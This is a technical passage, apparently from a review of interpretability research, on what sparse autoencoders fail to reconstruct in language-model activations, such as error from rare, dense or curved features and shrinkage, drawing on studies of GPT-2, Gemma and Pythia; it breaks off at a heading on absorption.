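A network with random weights can show how much structure comes from the text alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with several versions that had random weights: one with every weight replaced, one that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors into which the network turns its input tokens), and one with the published weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

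They then scored how well a language model could explain the latents, using a test similar to that of Engels and colleagues. The model described a latent, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding of a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks.

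Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random networks, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, this spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents at every depth responded mostly to one or a few tokens.

Training cannot have created the structure in a random network's activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of sparse features, which a random network passes on, or that the network's architecture creates or amplifies such structure. They don't settle which explanation is right. Either way, a latent that is easy to describe may reflect a pattern in the text that the network never learned to use. This also weakens the comparison in which Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on parts of the remainder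 and found latents that a language model could describe. Those latents may be real patterns in the activations that play no part in the network's predictions.

### Is removing the remainder worse than random damage?

Whether the network uses the remainder is a causal question, so researchers have tried to answer it by changing activations. They often measure the result with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities $P$ that the network originally gave to each possible next token with the probabilities $Q$ that it gives after the change:

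$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses. Suppose the probabilities of three tokens are originally 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after the change. If the actual next token is the one with probability 0.5, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. If the network ignored the remainder, the reconstructions should have done less damage than the random points, but they did more. In the residual stream, they raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, which moves information between positions, the ratio was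 only 0.9 to 1.7. SAEs tend to return vectors that are too short, but this did not explain the gap.

Gurnee also looked at individual tokens. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and others did far more. The average therefore combines many nearly harmless remainders with some very harmful ones.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to the choice of random points. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. For example, if half of the variance lies in 10 of 768 dimensions, a difference between two activations has about half of its squared length there on average, while a change in a uniformly random direction has only about 1.3%. If the network responds mainly to directions along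 which its activations vary, uniformly random changes will look harmless.

An earlier attempt to fix this had a flaw of its own. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had moved each activation towards another real activation, or towards a random point from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving an activation a quarter of the way towards something else also removes a quarter of the original. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this loss accounts for a good part of the effect. They replaced the direction with the difference between two other activations, neither of them the original:

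$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\|x_1 - x_2\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the change. Artificial activations with a matching mean and covariance worked almost equally well as $x_1$ and $x_2$.

SAE reconstructions no longer did unusual damage when compared with these changes. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small the two effects were nearly equal, though the match varied considerably between layers. This resolves Gurnee's puzzle, but it is evidence against the idea that the remainder is unused. If the network ignored the remainder, removing it would do much less damage than an equally long change based on ordinary differences between activations, but it does about as much. Lee and Heimersheim also found that SAEs with a lower L0 leave remainders that do more damage per unit of length, as one would expect if a tighter limit on latents pushes more useful material into the remainder.

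### Activation plateaus

Damage to the output is not proportional to the size of the change in activations. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately.

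Their explanation is that the network suppresses interference, for example with negative offsets that remove every reading below a threshold. A small random change spreads over many features and leaves each reading below the threshold, while a change towards another real activation concentrates on fewer features and crosses the threshold sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel found shorter plateaus towards real activations, but Lee and Heimersheim later criticised this comparison. With the corrected directions, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result.

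Plateaus come from training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak and colleagues moved step by step from one activation to another and found that the output stayed nearly constant over large regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. Randomly initialised models had no such plateaus, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. So although random networks have latents that are easy to describe, they lack the regions that make a network robust to small changes in its activations.

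Rotating a vector by 40° moves its end by 0.68 of its length, and the square of that distance is 47% of the vector's squared length. Remainders are usually smaller. If the network responded to them as it does to random changes, most would stay on the plateau and do no harm. The measured damage suggests that remainders point in more sensitive directions than random changes do, although the comparison is rough because Heimersheim and Mendel used short inputs and a very early layer. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the model is more sensitive along some directions than others when activations at an early layer (layer 2 by default) are changed but keep their length.

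The plateaus themselves do not seem to depend on the remainder. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by replacing each active latent of a real activation with another that is active about equally often. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than around real ones, even when the researchers also matched the overlaps between the latents. The artificial activations had no remainder, but in a separate test the researchers found that reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference.

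### Remainders in a working circuit

Averages over all kinds of text can't show what the remainder is for. Researchers examined this in 2025 for one task in Gemma 2 2B. They started from a circuit (the part of a network that performs a particular task) that Marks and colleagues had described in terms of SAE latents. Marks and colleagues included each SAE's remainder as a component of the circuit, so the latents and remainders together reproduce the activations exactly.

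The task was to choose a verb after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The verb must agree with "girls", so "go" is right and "goes" is wrong. The researchers scored the network by the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They then placed each altered version of the network on a scale called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

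Here $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ is the score of the altered version, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every component is set to its average over the data set. The full model has a faithfulness of 1. The evaluation used only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly favored the right verb, because the ratio becomes unstable when that preference is weak.

Replacing the remainders at the last token with their averages in every layer but the last two reduced faithfulness to 0.13. An average keeps whatever all the prompts have in common, so this result means that the remainders contain information specific to each prompt that the network depends on.

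The researchers then left the remainders at their averages and restored about 25 important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values. Faithfulness rose to roughly 0.8. They had expected restoring a single "plural subject" latent to be enough, but it was not. They propose that the network computes some features over several layers and that the SAEs cannot represent the unfinished versions, which therefore end up in the remainder. The remainders may also contain complete features that the SAEs missed. Restoring the later latents would repair the output in either case.

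A commenter suggested that the later layers may fail only because a reconstruction without its remainder is unlike any activation they normally receive. The remainder would then matter only because it makes the vector resemble a normal activation. The commenter proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder separately, since only the nonlinear part would matter in this case. Engels and colleagues had found that both parts reduce the downstream loss, but they did not test this task.

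The researchers replied that when they took the remainder from a prompt with the other grammatical number and inserted it into the original run, the logit of the other verb rose. This is hard to reconcile with the commenter's explanation, because a remainder that only made the vector look normal would not be expected to favour that verb. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present. The researchers describe their results, which cover one kind of sentence in one model, as preliminary.

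### Explaining less variance and losing less

If later layers use some parts of an activation more than others, an SAE could leave a larger remainder and still do less damage. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found such a case. Much of the activation at one layer is information carried over from earlier layers, so they fitted a linear map with an offset that predicts the activation at a later layer from an earlier one:

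$$h_{\text{later}} \approx A\, h_{\text{earlier}} + c$$

They trained the later SAE only on the part of the activation that this map does not predict. To rebuild the full activation, they passed the earlier layer's reconstruction through the map and added the later SAE's output.

On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers, ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78.0% to 86.4%, compared with 82.3% to 90.2%), so they left a larger remainder. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four activations with reconstructions computed from a normal run of the model, the ReSAEs raised the loss less than the ordinary SAEs did. With 320 latents per activation, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

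In a harder test, each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with 40 or 80 latents, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. On Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, and ordinary SAEs by 1.59 to 2.37.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use latents to represent variance that the model merely passes along. The comparison is uneven, though, because a ReSAE reconstruction at the fourth layer combines latents from all four layers, so it can use about four times as many as the ordinary SAE at that layer. ReSAEs were also usually worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier without harming its accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that the size of a remainder is a poor guide to how much the network needs it.

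Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction. These SAEs leave a large remainder, but removing it has little effect on the predictions. This is the best evidence that later layers can do without a large part of an activation.

Lee and Heimersheim extended the change further in the same direction and measured the KL divergence. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where the average distance between two activations is about 82, the KL divergence along the remainders of end-to-end SAEs stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Along the remainders of ordinary SAEs, it followed nearly the same curve as along the difference between two activations. So changes along the end-to-end remainders have little effect up to a certain length.

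For example, suppose the later layers compute $\text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b)$. The activation (3, 1) gives 4, and so does the reconstruction (4, 0). Removing the remainder (−1, 1) therefore doesn't change the output, even though the network used both numbers of the original activation. Subtracting the remainder again leads to (5, −1), which gives 5.

A low KL divergence does not show that the original computation ignored the remainder, because the reconstruction can produce the right output through a different computation. To address this, Braun and colleagues proposed a variant of the end-to-end SAE that also has to reproduce the activations at later layers. Lee and Heimersheim expected the latents of end-to-end SAEs to influence the output more than ordinary SAE latents do, but found that they did not. They suspect that the directions of the basic end-to-end version are too evenly spread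 over the space.

### Latents that never fire

An SAE's latents can also be unused. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether latents that point along a known feature respond when that feature is present. He used a toy network that stores 22 of its 32 features in 8 dimensions. For each stored feature, he found the latent with the closest direction and presented the feature alone 500 times. He called the latent causally inert if it never activated.

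In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired. Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of the features that pass a standard similarity test, but it is a share of all 22 pairs. In a second run, 18 features passed the test, and 3 of them (17%) had inert latents. In a good SAE, 22 features passed, and 2 of them (9%) had inert latents, whose directions matched almost perfectly.

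These two cases came from pairs of features with opposite directions. The SAE had one latent for the shared axis, and its encoder keeps only positive values, so the latent fires for only one feature of the pair. The toy network does use the other feature. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for that feature rose strongly, while the other outputs hardly changed.

Inert latents are therefore a fault in how the SAE reads the activation, and they don't show that the network ignores anything. An analyst who watches only the silent latent can miss a feature that the network uses. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 matched a latent under a looser standard of similarity, and 1 of those latents never fired, which is too few cases to estimate a rate.

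### What "never" requires

The claim that the network never uses some part of the remainder covers every possible input. Suppose a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(b - 5)$ and $b$ lies between 0 and 4 on every text in the test set. Deleting $b$ changes nothing on those texts, but on a rare text with $b = 7$ the layer would output 2. If an experimenter tests 2 million independent tokens and finds no effect, the effect could still occur up to about 1.5 times per million tokens, at 95% confidence. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the true upper limit is higher.

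The claim that the network never uses the remainder also covers every later layer and token position. The residual stream carries a change forward, and attention can pass it to other tokens. Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token and still found a gap between reconstructions and random points at the tokens that followed. Later layers can also compensate for damage, which makes a component look less important than it is. If two layers can supply the same fact, the second may do so only when the first fails, so removing the input to either one alone would leave the output unchanged.

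Removing the parts together must also be harmless. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, both equal to 4. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 4, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Something similar happened in the Gemma circuit. Replacing the remainders of a few neighbouring layers with their averages did moderate damage in the early and middle layers. Doing this across eight layers did much more damage, and for layers 11 to 18 faithfulness fell to about 0.3.

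Joint changes can also do less damage than the separate changes suggest. Poduval and colleagues found that replacing four layers at once with ordinary SAEs increased the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate increases, especially when the SAEs had few latents. One possible reason is that the SAEs at different layers lose the same information, so the sum counts that loss more than once. Adding up separate tests can therefore overstate or understate the importance of the remainders.

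No finite experiment could test a remainder on all inputs, at all later layers and in all combinations. Experiments can test the narrower claim that deleting the remainder makes little difference on a particular set of texts, at a particular layer. For ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 and Pythia-1.4B, that claim is false for the remainder as a whole. It may still be true for parts of the remainder, and the results for end-to-end SAEs suggest that such parts can be large.

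## Is the remainder structure that the method cannot resolve?

Removing the remainder of an ordinary SAE harms the network's predictions, so the remainder probably contains information that the network uses and the SAE fails to represent. An SAE can miss such information because its dictionary is too small to have a latent for every feature, or because the information has a structure that no sum of a few directions matches well.

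### Rare and weak features

Suppose feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens with strength $a_i$, and all feature directions are perpendicular. Leaving the feature out of the dictionary adds $p_i a_i^2$ to the average squared error. An SAE with a limited number of latents therefore minimizes this error by representing the features with the largest $p_i a_i^2$ and omitting those that are rare or weak.

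A single rare feature has little effect on training. If a feature of strength 1 is active on one token in ten million, omitting it adds 0.0000001 to the average squared error. With 50 features of strength 1 active at a time, that raises the FVU by about two billionths. The feature would also be active only about a hundred times in a billion tokens of training text.

The skipped features together can still make up a large remainder. If they have equal strengths and their frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error from all features beyond the first $N$ shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. In the fit by Engels and colleagues, the part of the FVU that shrinks with dictionary size fell as $N^{-0.317}$. If rare features fully explain that part, halving it takes almost nine times as many latents, and reaching features ten times as rare takes nearly six times as many.

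For example, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The model could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (recounted in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, *Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025).

This suggests that the dictionary was too coarse, but it does not measure how much of the remainder consists of missing features. The network might represent a borough as a combination of more general properties, such as "place in London" and "south of the river". An SAE could then rebuild the activation well without a latent for the borough.

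### A dictionary for clinical text

If an SAE's main problem is a shortage of latents, training it on a narrower range of text should help, because it no longer needs latents for other kinds of text. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with SAEs of the same capacity from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text.

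At every L0, the clinical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance, and replacing activations with their reconstructions did less harm to the model's predictions. Their latents were also more specific. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the ear or sensations of taste, while the Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an".

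The clinical SAEs' remainder was smaller than the Gemma Scope SAEs' remainder and more nonlinear, as a linear map of the activation predicted less of it. This fits the model by Engels and colleagues, in which latents for missing features should shrink only the linear part.

The nonlinear share of the remainder can rise even as the nonlinear error falls. Suppose the FVU falls from 0.30, of which 0.15 is nonlinear, to 0.15, of which 0.12 is nonlinear. The nonlinear share rises from 50% to 80%, but the nonlinear error falls from 0.15 to 0.12. However, O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for their clinical SAEs, and they define that measure relative to the variance of the whole activation. Taken literally, this means that their SAEs left less linear error but more nonlinear error.

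The comparison favors the clinical SAEs in some ways. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples in a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the layout of the text. They also trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens in the data set, which left little unseen text. Still, the result is good evidence that part of what a general SAE fails to reconstruct on medical text is ordinary structure that a dictionary of the same size could represent.

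### Variation spread over many directions

Extra latents help much less with variation that is spread evenly over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this with a simple model of an activation:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents something stable, such as a word that recurs in a certain kind of text. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, has an average squared length of 1, and varies equally along $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$. The dictionary is perfect because it contains exactly these $k$ directions. A TopK rule then selects $K$ entries.

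Let $R_K$ be the squared length that the rule recovers from the spread-out part. Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{k-1}\Big(2\ln\big(2(k-1)\big) + 2\Big)$$

so the recovered share is at most of the order of $K \log k / k$. If $K$ stays fixed while the number of directions grows, the share goes to zero.

For $K = 50$ and $k = 2{,}000$, the bound is about 46%, but the true share is about 17%. The 50 largest of 1,999 Gaussian entries are those more than about 2.24 standard deviations from zero, and their squares are on average 6.8 times the mean square of all the entries. The bound is loose because the proof treats all 50 as if they were as large as the largest one, with a square 18.6 times that mean. The formula $2(K/k)\ln(k/K)$ gives a closer estimate, 18% in this case.

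Even with a perfect dictionary, about 83% of the spread-out part stays in the remainder. The SAE would need about 250 latents per activation to recover half of it. By a rough calculation, a much larger dictionary, with a million random directions in the same 2,000 dimensions, could recover about 30% of the spread-out part with 50 latents at the best possible strengths.

An SAE with an L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ on the total strength of its latents does even worse on such variation. The best code sets every entry smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda/2$ is twice the typical size of an entry, the SAE recovers about 1% of the spread-out part. The stable direction keeps nearly all of its strength as long as $a$ is much larger than $\lambda/2$.

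Ma and colleagues used this asymmetry to motivate a test of latents that seem to represent reasoning. As in earlier work, they ranked an SAE's latents by how much more active they were on reasoning text than on other text, and took the top 100 as candidates. Text that contains step-by-step reasoning often contains words like "wait", and an SAE may represent the word while dropping most of the varied content around it. In 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the candidate latents. No candidate in their follow-up tests tracked reasoning reliably. These experiments show that the latents respond to cues, but not that the remainder contains reasoning. Ma and colleagues also say that the theory is not a model of how SAEs train.

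The calculation depends on how the variation is spread, not on what it means. If the network stored 2,000 useful quantities along perpendicular directions, all varying all the time, a TopK SAE would reconstruct them as poorly as it reconstructs Gaussian noise. Failure to find a sparse description is therefore weak evidence that the content is noise.

### Dense latents

SAEs do represent some dense structure, with latents that are active very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that such latents were by-products of training because they are hard to interpret, and some had added penalties to get rid of them.

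Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the subspace spanned by a trained SAE's dense latents, removed it from every activation, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and the SAE trained on those activations still had many dense latents. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

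The second SAE did not develop new dense latents along other directions, but it would have if training produced them regardless of the data. This supports the view that dense latents reflect something dense in the activations. Longer training also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that ranges from −2 to 2 needs one latent for its positive values and one for its negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the best L1-trained SAE for a single such quantity. When the penalty is small, the SAE needs only one latent if the quantity is active less than half the time, and two opposite ones if it is active more often.

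Sun and colleagues identified the function of some dense latents. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the end of the network, promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group lies largely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Removing one of these latents changed how spread out the predicted probabilities were, and the change was much smaller when they held the network's normalisation fixed. These directions thus affect the output by changing the length of the activation, and an experimenter who measured only their direct effect on the logits would wrongly conclude that they are unused.

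Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, so they can't be examples of what the remainder contains. But they make it plausible that some of the dense component in Engels and colleagues' model is useful to the network.

### A dense path around the SAE

If part of an activation is dense, it may be better to remove that part before looking for sparse features. Deng, Jin and colleagues did this in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026) by adding a linear bottleneck in parallel with the SAE. The bottleneck compresses the activation to a few numbers, none of which has to be zero, and expands them again, so the SAE has to reconstruct only the rest.

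At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a bottleneck of 24 numbers, about 1% of the activation's 2,304 dimensions, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, the remaining latents also did better on tests that use only a few of them to detect a concept.

Deng and colleagues then removed the part of the activation that the bottleneck had absorbed, which made the network's loss 7.5 times as large. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which point almost the same way as the bottleneck's directions, made it 2.8 times as large. Removing the absorbed part also reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic of exam questions from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 latents related to topics hardly changed that accuracy.

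The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is hard to interpret. Removing nearly identical directions should have similar effects, so either the small difference between them matters a lot or the two procedures remove different amounts along them. A bottleneck can amplify what it passes on, so subtracting its output could reverse the sign of the activation's components along those directions. Whatever the cause, the absorbed part is clearly important to the network.

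In a standard SAE, many latents together represent the dense part, which is why removing 787 of the best-aligned latents made the loss only 2.9 times as large. The dense part therefore affects the remainder mainly by using up latents. If an SAE may use 60 latents per activation and 20 of them represent structure that is always present, 40 are left for everything specific to the token.

### Curved features

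Some properties have values that lie on a smooth curve or surface, here called a manifold, instead of along a single direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) includes such features in a model of the activations by giving each feature its own subspace, in which it can take any value.

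Suppose the values of such a feature lie on a circle, and an SAE has $n$ evenly spaced directions around it but can use only one at a time. With 4 directions it leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, with 8 it leaves 5%, and with 16 it leaves 1.3%. If it can use two directions at once, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

An SAE with an L1 penalty gains from having more latents even when fewer could reconstruct the same points. Rebuilding the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the unit circle takes a strength of 0.71 from each of the latents pointing in those two directions, or 1.41 in total, while a single latent pointing at it needs only 1. In the circle experiments in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, SAEs slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with more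 latents, each active on a smaller part of it.

Curved features therefore compete with rare ones for latents. If $n$ latents cover a circle of radius 1 and one is active at a time, the error is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so the next latent reduces it by about $2\pi^2/(3n^3)$. If the circle is active on 1% of tokens and already has 100 latents, adding another reduces the average error about as much as adding a latent for a new feature of strength 1 that appears once in 15 million tokens.

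Surfaces with more dimensions can take up far more latents. With $n$ latents on a surface of $d$ dimensions, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, which is $n^{-0.2}$ for ten dimensions. Even after thousands of latents, adding another to such a surface can reduce the error more than using it for a rarer feature, which leaves rarer features in the remainder.

For a surface of about six dimensions, the exponent of the scaling curve would be −0.33, close to the −0.317 that Engels and colleagues measured. The error could therefore fall slowly because of rare features, curved common features, or both, and the exponent alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

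Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colors at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related outputs also changed smoothly. The network therefore responds to the curve between the days as well as to the days themselves.

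They then trained five types of SAE and asked how many latents it takes to rebuild each curve. An ideal SAE would use a small fixed group, with one latent for each dimension of the curve's subspace, but the trained SAEs needed far more. Each latent covered a limited stretch of the curve, and the stretches overlapped. On the curve for years, many latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

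Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It spreads the structure across the dictionary but does not necessarily lose it, because an SAE with a small reconstruction error must preserve the curve in some form. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, so their results are evidence that latents are a poor guide to curved features, but only indirect evidence that curved features make up the remainder. In a test with 48 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, whether the SAE found compact groups depended on how many latents it could use. It did best with about four, and worse with fewer or more.

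### What a perfectly trained SAE would leave behind

Some of these failures could come from imperfect training. Dorrell excludes that possibility by assuming that training an SAE with an L1 penalty finds the best solution and that the encoder makes no mistakes. The loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total strength of the latents, whose directions all have length 1. At a solution that small changes cannot improve, the remainder must satisfy certain conditions.

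Take a missing feature with direction $u$ (of length 1) and a strength $s$ with mean $\bar{s}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For every latent $d$ in the dictionary, with direction $w_d$, the condition is

$$-\,w_d \cdot u \;\in\; \lambda \cdot \text{range of } \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma^2} \text{ on inputs where latent } d \text{ is off}$$

where the range runs from the smallest value to the largest. If the condition fails, the SAE can lower its loss by letting latent $d$ take over part of the missing feature.

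Suppose the missing feature has strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Then $\bar{s}$ is 0.01 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.0099. If the feature is sometimes present when latent $d$ is off, multiplying the range by $\lambda$ gives −0.1 to 10. The feature can therefore stay in the remainder as long as its overlap with every such latent is at most 0.1. Features that vary independently of the dictionary usually meet this requirement.

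A well-trained SAE should leave behind features that are unrelated to its latents, but not untouched subtypes of them. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and the missing feature is "labrador", the feature is always absent when the "dog" latent is off. The range then shrinks to the single value −0.1, so the overlap would have to be exactly 0.1 to leave the feature untouched. With any other overlap, the "dog" latent has to absorb some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This absorption changes what the latent means and is partly caused by the method.

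Dorrell tested these conditions on GPT-2 small SAEs trained on English web text. On code, the remainder violated the conditions most clearly for latents that respond to spaces. These latents respond to formatting in the web text, and an SAE trained on code could have used them to capture more of the structure. As in the clinical results, a dictionary that is close to optimal for one kind of text can miss learnable structure in another.

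If the dictionary can grow without limit, the condition is simply that every remainder has a length of at most $\lambda$, because no new latent can then reduce the loss. One solution gives each activation farther than $\lambda$ from the offset its own latent. If the activation is at distance $L$, its latent points straight at it with strength $L - \lambda$, leaving a remainder of length $\lambda$. Activations within $\lambda$ of the offset get no latent. A perfect SAE of unlimited size would leave only small remainders, but it would do so by storing activations instead of finding features.

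Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not guarantee one. They apply to the L1 penalty, but a TopK SAE has no $\lambda$. For dense structure in a TopK SAE, the closest substitute is the bound by Ma and colleagues.

### Which better method?

The claim that the remainder is unresolved structure usually amounts to saying that a better method would find it. On a fixed set of activations, a better method always exists, because a dictionary with one latent per activation can rebuild even Gaussian noise. No result could refute the claim unless its defender specifies the method, how many latents it may use, and how much it should reduce the remainder on activations held out from training.

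O'Neill and colleagues came close to meeting this standard. They predicted that training SAEs only on medical text, with the same number of latents, would shrink the remainder on that text. This prediction could have failed, but the remainder did shrink.

The claim that rare features make up the whole remainder can also be tested. According to the fit by Engels and colleagues, quadrupling their largest dictionary to about 4 million latents should lower the FVU from 0.219 to about 0.207, and no number of latents should bring it below 0.186. Anyone who makes the claim has to predict that the error will eventually fall below this floor, and say at roughly what dictionary size. If the error levels off instead, other explanations, including dense structure, become more likely.

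Anyone who claims that the remainder contains dense structure should say how many dimensions that structure has. If it has 24, a bottleneck of 24 numbers should reduce the remainder by more than 24 extra active latents would. If it has 2,000, a bottleneck that wide could remove the remainder completely, but the bottleneck would have almost as many numbers as the activation, so the researcher would understand the activation no better.

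## Did the method itself produce the remainder?

Dense or curved structure in the activations is hard for an SAE, but an SAE can also leave a large remainder when the activations are exactly the kind of data it assumes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations of 100 numbers each. They drew 3,200 random feature directions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths, with nothing else added. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the dictionary had room for every feature.

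When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, leaving 29% in the remainder. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

Some of this remainder may be impossible for any method to remove. A search for the sparsest explanation needs an estimated $k \log(d/k)$ dimensions. Here that is 20 × ln 160 ≈ 101 before constant factors, and the activations have only 100. So the experiment shows that a clean sum of features can leave a large remainder, but not how much of it a better SAE would remove.

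### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty on the total strength of the latents causes one error that is easy to derive. Suppose a feature is present at strength $a$, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction. If the SAE gives that latent the strength $z$, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive $z$ the slope of this loss is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

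With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best strength is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct strength of 1. A tenth of the feature stays in the remainder, along the feature's direction, every time the feature appears. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best strength is 0 and the remainder contains the whole feature.

The missing share of a feature's squared length is $(\lambda/2a)^2$, where $a$ is the feature's strength, so weak features lose a larger share than strong ones. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 1% at strength 1 and 25% at strength 0.2. This is why an SAE with an L1 penalty can lose nearly all of the variation that is spread thinly over many directions, as Ma and colleagues showed.

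Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced shrinkage to the encoder both deciding which latents are active and estimating how strong they are, when only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated SAE separates the two jobs and applies the penalty only to the first. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for similar accuracy. Scaling up an ordinary SAE's output doesn't fully correct the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns. TopK SAEs avoid this form of shrinkage because they have no L1 penalty.

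A reconstruction can be shorter than the activation without shrinkage, because leaving out a perpendicular remainder also shortens the vector. A remainder holding 20% of the activation's squared length would be enough to explain the 10% shortfall in the Gemma SAEs.

### Absorption

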